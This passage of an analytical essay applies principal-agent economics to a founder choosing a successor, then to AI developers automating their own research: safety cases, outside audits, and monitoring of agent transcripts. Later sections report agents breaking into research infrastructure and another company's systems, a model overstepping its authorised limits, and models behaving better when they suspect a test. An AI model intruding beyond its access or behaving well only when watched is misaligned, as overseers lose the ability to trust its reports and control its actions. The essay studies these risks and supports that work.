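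Agents' own houses may have been better in ways the data didn't record, which would explain part of the gap. Hiring an agent may still be wise, since the comparison doesn't show that clients would do better without one. But the commission was supposed to make the agent pursue the client's goal, since both gain from a higher price, and his share of that gain is too small to make him work for it as an owner would. The client sees only an expert's advice that the offer is a good one, so she has no breach to report.

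### Institutions that watch each other

Nobody outside a court can predict its judgments exactly. If both sides could, they would usually settle and save the legal fees. People accept judgments anyway because they know something about how the court reaches them, which is the same kind of general knowledge that Vinge's principle requires a founder to have. Several safeguards make this knowledge worth having, and each requires someone who can notice a breach and someone who can act on it.

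| Safeguard | Who must notice a breach | Who must be able to stop or punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Divided powers | Holders of the other offices | The same people, by withholding money or consent |
| Appeal | The losing party, then a higher court | The higher court, if officials obey it |
| Audit | An auditor with access to the records | Owners, regulators or courts that act on the report |
| Professional licensing | Other members of the profession | A board that can withdraw the licence |
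| Fiduciary duty | The client, or someone who can trace the money | A court that can take away the profit |

Where powers are divided, an official who wants to misuse public money needs help from people who have their own reasons to refuse. James Madison defended the American version in 1788 by arguing that each branch of government would have the means and a personal motive to resist the others. Citizens don't have to understand every decision as long as the branches stay rivals. If one party controlled every branch, or copies of one program filled every office, the powers would still be formally divided, but the branches would no longer check each other.

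Appeals work because lower courts have to give reasons, and checking those reasons usually takes less work than hearing the whole case again. The higher court must still be able to recognise a bad reason. A higher court that overturned decisions at random would do more harm than good if the lower court was usually right. A reader of Schneier's 2023 essay complained that when a bank replaces its loan officer with an algorithm, rejected applicants have nobody left to appeal to.

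An auditor can't check everything, so audits work mostly by deterrence. If audits catch one theft in twenty, the penalty has to be at least twenty times what the thief gains. If a cleverer thief is caught only once in a thousand thefts, the penalty for stealing £1 million would have to be £1 billion, which few people could pay. Heavier penalties can therefore make up for weak detection only up to a point, whether the auditor is examining a company's books or an AI developer's safety claims. The penalty must also fall on someone who cares about the loss. Schneier wants the law to hold people and companies responsible for what their AI systems do, though he accepts that there may not always be a responsible human behind them.

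Licensing gives patients grounds to trust a surgeon whose technique they can't judge. It relies on the judgment of other surgeons and gives the surgeon a lot to lose, since he can't practise without a licence. Its weakness is that colleagues may be slow to report each other. A successor smarter than everyone else would have no colleagues qualified to judge it, except perhaps other successors.

Fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interests. Schneier gives doctors, lawyers and accountants as examples, and Miller and Harding, in *Fiduciaries and Trust*, describe the principle as central to common-law legal systems. English courts enforce one part of it very strictly. A trustee who secretly profits from his position must hand over the profit, even if he acted in good faith and the beneficiary lost nothing. The court only has to decide whether he stood to gain from the choice.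 A judge who knows little about investments can often do that, but may be unable to tell whether the trustee made the best investment.

This rule depends less than the other safeguards on the enforcer being as clever as the agent. But a court can confiscate only what it recognises as a gain. Trustees usually want money, so a court knows what to look for, whereas a successor might want something that nobody thought to forbid.

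### Is good law enough?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that a shared law would protect people even from agents far more capable than themselves. He wrote *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) after a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He asks readers to imagine having to choose a new country to live in. They would look for one where others valued their skills, good things were cheap, and the authorities kept theft and violence in check. They would not choose by consulting a survey of the inhabitants' values.

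Hanson reasons in the same way about robots. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding, like good immigrants. Once they are vastly more capable, choosing robots is more like choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mainly need their neighbours to respect their property. Hanson expects humans to have a long and prosperous future if robots use the same law with people as among themselves. To seize human savings, a robot would then have to break the law that protects its own property from other robots.

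In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson applies this approach to chains of successors. The philosopher David Chalmers had described an ideal in which people could prove that their AI systems, and every system those systems went on to create, would always have certain benign values. Hanson would prefer contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties. He considers this far easier and safer than the controls such a proof would require, and sees many successful precedents in history. If the contracts worked, nobody would have to prove anything about AIs many generations later. But someone has to enforce a contract after the generation that paid has lost its power. Courts do carry out the wills of people long dead, partly because the living want the same for their own wills.

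A commenter on the 2009 post asked why designers who could make robots value obedience to the law wouldn't also give them other good values. Law also can't constrain an agent that can overpower or outwit its enforcers. Another commenter objected that people mainly fear a single AI seizing all power, so the law would need effective ways to prevent that. He thought that fair markets had appeared only when people finally stopped the most powerful from cheating, and that there would be nobody to do this in a world with one dominant AI.

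*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a response to Hanson, accepts that sharing an AI's values would in principle be much better for people than trading with it. A person gains a lot from buying and selling in the world economy, but would gain far more if everyone in it wanted above all to please her. However, it is hard to find out whether an AI has the right values, because people can't predict how a smarter agent would pursue a given set of values and so can't easily tell from its actions whether it has them. They can check much more easily whether it follows a simple rule. The essay compares this to judging a company. Outsiders can find out, with some effort, whether a company gave its workers proper toilet breaks, but they would find it practically impossible to establish that its policy on breaks was the best one for everybody.

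The company example also shows that rules only cover harms someone has already thought of. If people pay a firm to make red paint cheaply, it may pollute the river until someone passes a law against it. Companies usually find new ways to cause harm slowly enough for legislators to catch up, but a much smarter agent might find them too quickly.

According to the response to Hanson, whether law or values matter more depends on how power is distributed. If one AI will quickly become able to control everything, its values matter most, because nobody could enforce laws against it. Law matters more if AI improves gradually and, for a long time, no single agent is stronger than the rest of society.

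Even a balance of power can end quickly. Suppose ten agents start with equal power, and nine of them would act together against the tenth if it broke the law. If the tenth doubles its power every year while the others grow by half, it will be stronger than all nine together within eight years. Six of the ten could also agree at any time to rob the other four.

The strong also have to want the law to cover the weak. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and in 1838 federal troops drove the Cherokee out. White Americans could deny the Cherokee the law's protection and still use the same courts to protect their own property because the two groups were easy to tell apart. Robots could exclude humans in the same way.

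Hanson is right as long as no agent or likely alliance can defeat the law's enforcers or hide from them, and the strong cannot easily exclude the weak from the law they use among themselves. If any of these conditions fails, the experts at his workshop were right to worry about values. A founder that hands its whole role to one successor creates such a case, unless others remain who are strong enough to hold that successor to the law. The founder could instead divide its role among several successors, each able to restrain the rest. But if they all came from one design, they might want the same things and have little reason to stop one another.

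## Shared goals and the choice of a successor

If nobody is strong enough to hold a successor to the law, the founder has to rely on what the successor wants. No two agents want exactly the same things, so the founder needs to know how large a difference in goals it can safely accept. The haulier could accept quite a large one, because her guide only had to choose between crossing and staying. But many decisions are matters of degree, such as how much to load or spend, and in those decisions even a small difference in goals changes what the agent does.

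### The cost of a biased agent

Economists usually study such decisions with a model that goes back to Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation*. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes its simplest form. The right decision for the trustor is a number between 0 and 1. She thinks every such number is equally likely, but the agent knows which one is right. Her loss is the square of the difference between the decision and the right number. The agent always prefers a decision that is higher than the right number by a fixed amount b, which is his bias.

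If she delegates, he overshoots by b every time and she loses b². If she decides without him, her best choice is ½, and her average loss is

∫₀¹ (x − ½)² dx = 1/12 ≈ 0.083.

So she should delegate if b² is less than 1/12, which means that b is less than about 0.29.

If the range of possible right answers has length L instead of 1, the expected loss from deciding alone is L²/12, and the largest bias the trustor should accept is 0.29L. Suppose a haulier knows that the right load for a lorry is between 20 and 30 tonnes. She should then accept a guide who consistently chooses a load up to 2.9 tonnes too heavy. If she could narrow the range to between 24 and 26 tonnes, she should accept no more than 0.58 tonnes of excess. A trustor who knows less should therefore tolerate more bias, provided she considers all the answers in the range equally likely. Anesi and Seidmann give an example with unequal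 chances in which greater uncertainty makes delegation less valuable.

She could also ask the agent for advice and make the decision herself. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 how little a biased adviser can credibly tell her. If b is 0.1, she wouldn't believe an exact number from him, because she knows he would exaggerate it. But he can credibly say whether the right number is above or below 0.3. She picks 0.15 if he says "below" and 0.65 if he says "above". He has no reason to lie about which side it is on, because when the right number is exactly 0.3 he would like 0.4, which is halfway between her two choices. Her average loss is 0.031, about three times what she would lose by delegating. If b is 0.25 or more, he can't credibly tell her anything.

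*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) concludes that trustors should delegate a decision rather than ask the agent for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with their uncertainty. It also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the trustor worse off unless the conflict is extreme. One likely reason is that an agent who expects a veto adjusts his proposals so that they are just acceptable to the trustor, and they then reveal less of what he knows.

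Limits set in advance work better than a veto in this model. In Holmström's version, the trustor does best to let the agent choose freely up to a cap, which falls as the agent's bias, b, grows. With a cap at 1 − b, her average loss is b² − 4b³/3 for b up to ½. The table compares her options, with losses multiplied by 1,000.

| Agent's bias | She decides alone | She hears advice, then decides | She delegates fully | She delegates with a cap |
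|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83 | 16 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 31 | 10 | 8.7 |
| 0.2 | 83 | 61 | 40 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 83 | 83 | 90 | 54 |
| 0.4 | 83 | 83 | 160 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 83 | 83 | 250 | 83 |

Anesi and Seidmann found that the trustor sometimes does better with a less expert agent than with one who knows everything relevant, as in these examples, even if both have the same bias. Suppose b is 0.4, so that her loss with the expert is 75 even under the best cap. She replaces him with someone who can tell only whether the right number is above or below ½, and she allows him just two decisions, 0.4 and slightly more than 0.9. When the right number is in the lower half, it is 0.25 on average, so he would like 0.65. He chooses 0.4 because it is very slightly closer to 0.65 than the higher number is. When the right number is in the upper half, he chooses the higher number. Her loss is then only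 43. If she gave the expert the same two options, he would use his extra knowledge mostly to get his own way, choosing the higher number whenever the right number was above 0.25, and her loss would be 112.

A founder could use this trick, or a cap, only if it could list the decisions it was willing to allow. Vinge's principle implies that it usually can't foresee a smarter successor's options well enough to make a good list.

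### Where the rule breaks down

The limit of 0.29 assumes that the trustor knows the agent's bias. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) considers this unrealistic for AI systems and studies trustors who are unsure of both an agent's values and his accuracy. In one example, a trustor may open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. She could instead delegate the decision to an agent, who first learns one value that the box does not contain. If he shared her goals, delegating would be worth 2.33. But he is equally likely to value opening the box 4 points more than she does or 3 points less. This lowers the value of delegating to 1.92, which is less than the 2 she gets by always opening the box, so she should decide for herself.

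The agent's errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. In Holmström's model, the loss from an uncertain bias is the average of the squared bias, b², so an agent who adds 0.3 half the time and subtracts 0.3 the other half causes a loss of 0.09, which is more than the loss from deciding alone. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) allows for this in a model of people who can delegate a decision to an AI system. The system's bias may average zero over many problems and still cause its user a loss on every one.

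Suppose a founder is 99 per cent sure that its successor has exactly the right goals, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the successor has a bias of B. Delegation is worthwhile if 0.01 × B² is less than 1/12, so B can be as high as 2.9. That is ten times the limit for a bias the founder is sure of, and nearly three times the whole range of right answers.

The limit for this unlikely but large bias depends heavily on how fast the losses grow. If the loss were the fourth power of the gap instead of the square, B could be no higher than about 1.06. The limit for a known bias would rise from 0.29 to 0.33, because the trustor's own worst guesses would also lead to larger losses. With steeper losses, a founder therefore has more reason to worry about unlikely, extreme differences in goals and slightly less reason to worry about small, known ones.

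Losses can also jump once an error in one direction passes a certain size. Suppose the ice breaks whenever a lorry carries over a tonne more than the right load. A guide who adds two tonnes to the right load is well within the haulier's limit of 2.9, but following his advice would sink every lorry. If she ignored him and always loaded 20 tonnes, she would make more trips than necessary but lose no lorries.

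In many workplaces the manager knows that a worker's interests may conflict with their own, but not whether they do. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) reproduced this in the laboratory in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*. A manager and a worker had three possible projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the worker's favourite project was the worst one for the manager. A manager who delegates does best to leave the worker free to choose if the chance of conflict is below 30 per cent, to rule out that project if the chance is between 30 and 48 per cent, and to allow only one project above that.

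When participants acting as managers delegated, they imposed tighter restrictions if conflict was more likely. But many preferred to ask the worker for a report and make the decision themselves, and the likelihood of conflict had no clear effect on whether they did so. Asking also worked better than the simplest theory predicted. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's, and distorted it when their interests differed. So managers got honest reports mainly when they could have delegated safely.

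The bias may also depend on how capable the agent is. Herrmann and colleagues call the range of decisions an agent can access its "reach". In their example, a trustor can try three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average, and opens a box only if its average isn't negative. She makes 0.67 per box. An agent with the same beliefs and goals can also open two better boxes, worth 2.5 and 5, and makes 1.9 per box. If an agent's worst options are better than her best one, she gains by delegating even if he is trying to harm her. But greater reach can just as easily give him access to options much worse than any of hers.

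Greater reach takes an agent into situations where nobody has compared his goals with the trustor's, so his effective bias may grow. Suppose an agent who is s times as accurate as the trustor loses her 1/(12s²) through ignorance, but has a bias of 0.05s. Her total loss is then

1/(12s²) + 0.0025s².

It is lowest when he is about 2.4 times as accurate as she is. An agent more than 5.7 times as accurate would be worse than no agent. Nobody knows whether bias grows with ability in this way, or at all. If it does grow in this way, a founder should prefer a moderately capable successor to the most capable one it can build.

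Herrmann and colleagues prove that a trustor who is willing to delegate every possible decision must see the agent's values as almost perfectly aligned with her own. She can accept much more misalignment if she delegates only certain decisions, or if she needs the agent to do better only on average. A founder that hands over its whole role can't limit which decisions it delegates. It can still settle for a successor that does better on average, but then it needs a fair idea of which decisions the successor will face.

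### Loyalty and ability in family firms

When the head of a family business retires, he can hand over to a relative, who may care more about the firm, or to an outsider from a much larger pool of managers. Firms that choose relatives are hard to compare with firms that choose outsiders, because families may choose partly by how they expect the business to do. *Inside the Family Firm* (Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2006) used a natural experiment to avoid this problem. It drew on Danish official registers to identify family ties in 5,334 changes of chief executive between 1994 and 2002, and found that a relative took over in a third of them.

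A relative took over in 39 per cent of cases when the departing chief's first child was a boy, compared with 29.4 per cent when it was a girl. The sex of a first child is more or less random, and it is unlikely to affect a firm's profits except through the choice of successor. Before the handover, the two groups of firms were similar in size, age and profitability, and the departing chiefs had similar numbers of children and divorces. If profits then changed differently in the two groups, the extra family successions were probably the cause.

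Bennedsen and colleagues measured operating profit as a percentage of the firm's assets, which averaged 6.5 per cent, and adjusted it for industry trends. Around the handover, profitability fell by at least 0.8 percentage points in firms with a first-born son, relative to the others. But the child's sex changed the choice of successor in only about 9.6 per cent of firms. For those firms to account for the whole difference, their profitability must have fallen by roughly eight points on average (0.8/0.096). The estimates are imprecise and vary with the method, and the paper's summary reports a fall of at least four points. An ordinary comparison of family and outside successors, without the natural experiment, shows a gap of only 0.8 to 1.4 points. That suggests families tended to appoint one of their own when the firm's prospects were good and an outsider when its prospects were poor.

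The outsiders were more likely to have run a company before and to have attended university. They helped most in fast-growing industries and in those with highly skilled workers. In industries where family succession was common, there was no significant difference. This fits the rule that a trustor should accept more bias when the agent's knowledge is worth more.

But the families could choose for ability partly because other arrangements protected them from a disloyal chief. Denmark's legal protection for owners is among the strongest in the world, which, as Bennedsen and colleagues point out, makes it harder for an outside chief to enrich himself at their expense. The gap in profitability was almost the same in firms where a relative of the old chief stayed on the board and could monitor the new one. Profit may also be the wrong measure of success, since a father may care more about seeing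 his son run the firm than about how much it earns.

The more recent *Planning for Family Succession* suggests that relatives other than the departing chief's children do worse than professional managers, while the children do not. This is hard to reconcile with the Danish result, because having a first-born son made it more likely that a child would take over but did not affect other relatives' chances. The study also describes succession as a long process that begins when the first child is born, with sons and daughters already differing in income, shares and board seats well before the handover. A parent who has spent thirty years preparing a successor may not have to choose between loyalty and ability. A founder that builds its successor has some of the same influence over both, if it knows how to use it.

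### A banker with the wrong goals

Sometimes the trustor does better with an agent whose goals differ from her own. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) argues that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation and less about employment than society does.

A government that shares society's goals can't keep a promise of low inflation, because once employers and unions have agreed on wages, it can create jobs by letting prices rise faster than they expected. They know this, so they agree on higher wages in advance. Suppose the government wants employment to be 2 per cent above the level the economy can sustain, and dislikes a point of inflation as much as a point of employment below that target. In a simple version of the model with squared losses, inflation settles at 2 per cent and employment doesn't rise.

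If a banker gives inflation w times as much weight as society does, average inflation falls to 2/w per cent. But he also does less to protect jobs from shocks such as a sudden rise in the price of oil. A fraction w/(1 + w) of each shock reaches employment, which is half for a banker with society's goals (w = 1) and seven-eighths for one with a w of 7. If shocks are typically about one percentage point, society does best with a w of about 7. Rogoff similarly finds that, in general, the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

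*Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* argues that giving the central bank a lower inflation target works better than appointing someone who cares too much about inflation, because the target doesn't make employment more variable. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, reply that such a banker can still be useful, even alongside targets and contracts, if the government can't write instructions for every circumstance, just as a founder can't for a smarter successor.

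Rogoff's banker makes up for a weakness in the government, which would break its promise if it kept control. The country that could not bring itself to retaliate might appoint a vengeful general for the same reason. In both cases the trustor knows which way the agent's goals differ from its own, and roughly how much, and chooses the agent because of that difference. A founder that can't tell what its successor wants has no such reason to welcome a difference.

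### How people learn what others want

People have a lot of evidence about each other's goals before they meet. Almost everyone dislikes pain, wants company and cares about their children, because humans share a biology and most grew up in some kind of family. An employer can be badly wrong about a new manager's honesty, but she can be sure that he won't give up food to count grains of sand. Fallenstein relied on the same fact when she argued that human values drift only within a narrow range. In the delegation model, shared biology limits how large an unknown bias can be, and the largest possible biases matter most when losses grow quickly with the size of the bias.

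People can draw conclusions about other humans from small samples of behaviour because they have a lifetime's experience of which human traits tend to go together. Someone who returns a lost wallet, for example, is probably honest in some other ways too. Nobody has comparable experience of minds with a different origin, yet people tend to judge them in the same way. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* distinguishes the mistake of expecting an AI system to behave like humans in general from the mistake of expecting it to share the user's own preferences.

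A human founder choosing a non-human successor lacks most of this evidence. A program trained on human writing may know exactly what people want, but this doesn't show that it shares their goals, because a competent fraud would know the same things. If the founder is a program and the successor is an edited copy, their common design may be better evidence of shared goals than two people ever have about each other. That evidence weakens as the founder changes more of the design, especially the parts that determine goals.

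People also learn from what others are willing to give up. Suppose the haulier thinks it equally likely that her guide does or doesn't care about her drivers. He then turns back at the edge of the ice and gives up his fee. If 80 per cent of guides who care would do this, and 10 per cent of those who don't, she should now be 89 per cent sure that he cares. She can judge this because she knows he needs the money. With a non-human successor, she may not know what counts as a sacrifice. A program that lets someone delete it may lose nothing if another copy is running elsewhere. An agent that expects to control everything later can accept almost any sacrifice now, just as an enemy can be honest until the stakes are high enough.

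Involuntary cues, such as a blush or a shaking voice, are useful because they are hard to control. But they are weak evidence even among humans, who usually do only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truth. People have no reason to expect the same signs from a successor that isn't human. If its designers trained it to win people's approval, it may well seem warm and sincere whether or not it shares their goals, in which case they can't judge its goals by its manner.

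Inspection is the only kind of evidence that could be better for a non-human successor than for a human one. A founder can pause a program, run a thousand copies of it in different situations, and record every step of its computation, none of which is possible with a job applicant. This was enough for Deep Blue, because its programmers had written its goal themselves. Inspection is harder when the goal emerges from training, since a founder can have every number in a neural network and still not know what those numbers make it do. The Go program KataGo was public for three years before anyone is known to have exploited its tendency to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring.

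A founder can accept a small bias in its successor's goals if the successor is much more capable, so it doesn't need to know those goals exactly. But it has to rule out large biases, including those that would appear only when the successor had options nobody had tested. When both are human, their shared biology rules out many of these biases before anyone looks for evidence, but with a non-human successor, the founder would have to rule them out by inspection.

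## Letting AI systems build their successors

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, published figures on how much their current AI systems contribute to building the next ones. People at both companies still decide which systems to train and release. But they increasingly base those decisions on code, experiments and analyses that AI systems produced, and they may soon be judging systems that are better researchers than they are. This puts them closer to the founder's position than any haulier or head of a family firm.

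### How much of the work AI already does

Anthropic rated its research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, and Anthropic found no area where it worked fully autonomously.

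In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents, programs that work through a task on their own, were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

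OpenAI and Anthropic each measured themselves, using methods they chose. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, and an agent may achieve less in a day than a researcher does in an hour. Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work that AI produced.

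METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided an outside check in November. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, had access to internal data and interviewed about 15 members of staff. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, chiefly to AI that assists researchers rather than working alone.

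Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These estimates came from interviews and informal polls, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who is at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why a twelvefold gain for researchers conflicts less with a doubling of progress than it seems to in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

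1. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. If each had contributed half of the growth and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Tripling it with the same experiments therefore takes nine times the labour.
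3. The easiest discoveries come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour as time goes on.

Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold gain, but stresses that it could be much more or less. If she is even nearly right, supervisors have far less time for each piece of work than before. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. One automated system reviewed their activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, for further automated review. About 50 a week went on to a person, which implies that this system sent a human reader one transcript in every one or two million. For most of the work, then, people are endorsing both the agents and the programs that monitor them.

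### What developers use in place of a proof

These companies assemble a safety case for the next model rather than asking for a proof that it will pursue the right goals. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long written such cases in safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extends the idea to training, which makes sense if a model can do harm before release.

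Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), describe four arguments a developer could make that an AI system is safe. The system may be unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards may stop it from causing one, or it may be trustworthy even though it could cause one. The fourth argument, for when AI systems are much more powerful, is that credible AI advisers vouch for the system. Developers have relied mostly on capability tests so far because they can show that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe without knowing anything about the system's goals.

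This argument will stop holding as AI systems improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce published research results from the code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had effectively mastered the test fifteen months later. A low score was some evidence that a model could not do research unaided, but a near-perfect score sets no upper limit on what the model can do.

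Developers therefore write down thresholds in advance. As Cotra describes Anthropic's policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if two conditions are met. Capabilities must be advancing, or Anthropic must expect them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation of the research must be a plausible cause. It has proved hard to decide whether a model has reached such a threshold. In May 2026 METR reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic had surveyed its staff, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

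According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it believed less than twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By early November Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra interpreted METR's figures to mean that it already had. Informed people disagree by only a few months about the timing, but a safety case that rests on what a model can't do may be out of date before its review is finished.

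In alignment tests, testers put a model in situations where it could deceive a user, exceed its permissions or cheat, and record what it does. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's limited internal use of a model trained to work on one problem for a long time. Staff saw kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

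Mowshowitz gives OpenAI some credit for this, but in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* he objects that anyone who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". KataGo's history partly supports him, since each round of retraining stopped the attacks used in training but left room for new ones. Still, OpenAI found these failures while few people had access to the model and it could still be switched off. Patching works well under those conditions, but failures that first appear when those conditions no longer hold are dangerous.

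### What an outside auditor adds

METR's reviews give the public an outside judgment that neither company could supply by itself. They are worth more than those of an auditor who always approves, because METR has been willing to disagree and its verdicts vary with the evidence. It openly criticised the February argument, but it found most of the evidence clearly presented in Anthropic's report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work.

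But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The concern about helping other developers is reasonable, and it will apply to most evidence of this kind. Readers are therefore in the position of Goldman's novice, who has to judge the expert without being able to judge the argument.

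METR also depends on what the company shows it. Its view of possible bottlenecks to further progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it was not confident in its final view. In September, before METR published its assessment, Anthropic repeated its plan to place outside evaluators within the company, with access comparable to that of its employees, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Better access would help answer questions like METR's about how fast the research is moving, but an evaluator with an employee's access would know only as much about a model's goals as the employees do.

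### When developers held back

OpenAI has held models back several times. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. The agents had also broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. For two weeks OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. Mowshowitz quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the largest planned run would stay on hold while smaller ones helped to "gather more evidence of alignment". OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

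In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the clearest case of a developer turning down a successor because of how it behaved in tests, and the decision was presumably expensive.

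In all of these cases the misbehaviour was visible. The agents broke into something, or the model overstepped in front of the testers. The refusals are therefore good evidence that OpenAI will act on a failure it can see, but they don't show what it would do with a model that behaved well throughout and that nobody understood. If developers reject only the models that misbehave in tests, the ones they keep will include some that behave well only in tests.

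Shelving a release also matters less here than it would for most products, because the developer can still use the model internally to help build the next one. A chain of successors depends on that internal use. METR found that the models behind the acceleration at Anthropic were ones the company had not released.

Restrictions on one model can also shift work to others. In the week after OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra in August, the computing power going to Astra-class training fell by 59.2 per cent. About 85 per cent of that lost computing power went to other models. OpenAI pointed this out and argued that discussions about the pace of AI should consider where the computing power freed by a restriction goes. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki has called for developers to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

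### Models that recognise a test

An alignment test is useful only if the model would behave the same way outside it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained models to read and reason about principles against covert action, such as secretly withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. In tests across more than 180 situations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's model o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for the smaller o4-mini.

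Part of this apparent thirtyfold improvement may have come from models getting better at noticing tests, a possibility the researchers said they could not rule out. The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation was probably a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, models acted covertly less often if they believed they were being tested and more often if they did not.

Anthropic ran into the same difficulty later that month with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system card, a document published with the model, reported that the model had voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. Researchers also suppressed patterns inside the network that seemed to represent this suspicion, and some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common. This method is a step towards the inspection that a founder would need because it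 does not depend on the model's own statements, but it works only as well as researchers can identify the right patterns.

A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly distort the evidence they provide. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of cases when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the testers will see it misbehave in only 0.5 per cent of all tests. If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, the 3/n rule would put the risk below about 1 per cent. But if it recognised 270 of them, only the other 30 are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and the limit rises to about 10 per cent. The testers can't make this correction because they don't know which tests the model recognised, and it may recognise a test without writing that it has.

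A model may behave better when it suspects a test simply because it has learned that such situations call for care, as a driver slows down near a police car. Only a model with some aim of its own would act like Sobel's adviser and save its lie for the decision that matters. The test results would look the same in both cases, and they wouldn't show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

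### When could people defer?

Everyone in this debate agrees that people cannot check the work of much more capable systems indefinitely. They disagree about whether some AI system could earn enough trust to take over the checking before people can no longer do it, and about what would have to support that trust.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, considers handing the research meant to make AI systems safe over to AI. He thinks this may be necessary, because human researchers may be too slow to keep up with AI, and that it has a real chance of working. People's trust would depend on their ability to evaluate the research. They can examine the output, as a referee examines a paper, or the process that produced it, for instance by studying how the system reasons and whether it has been reliable on similar work they could check.

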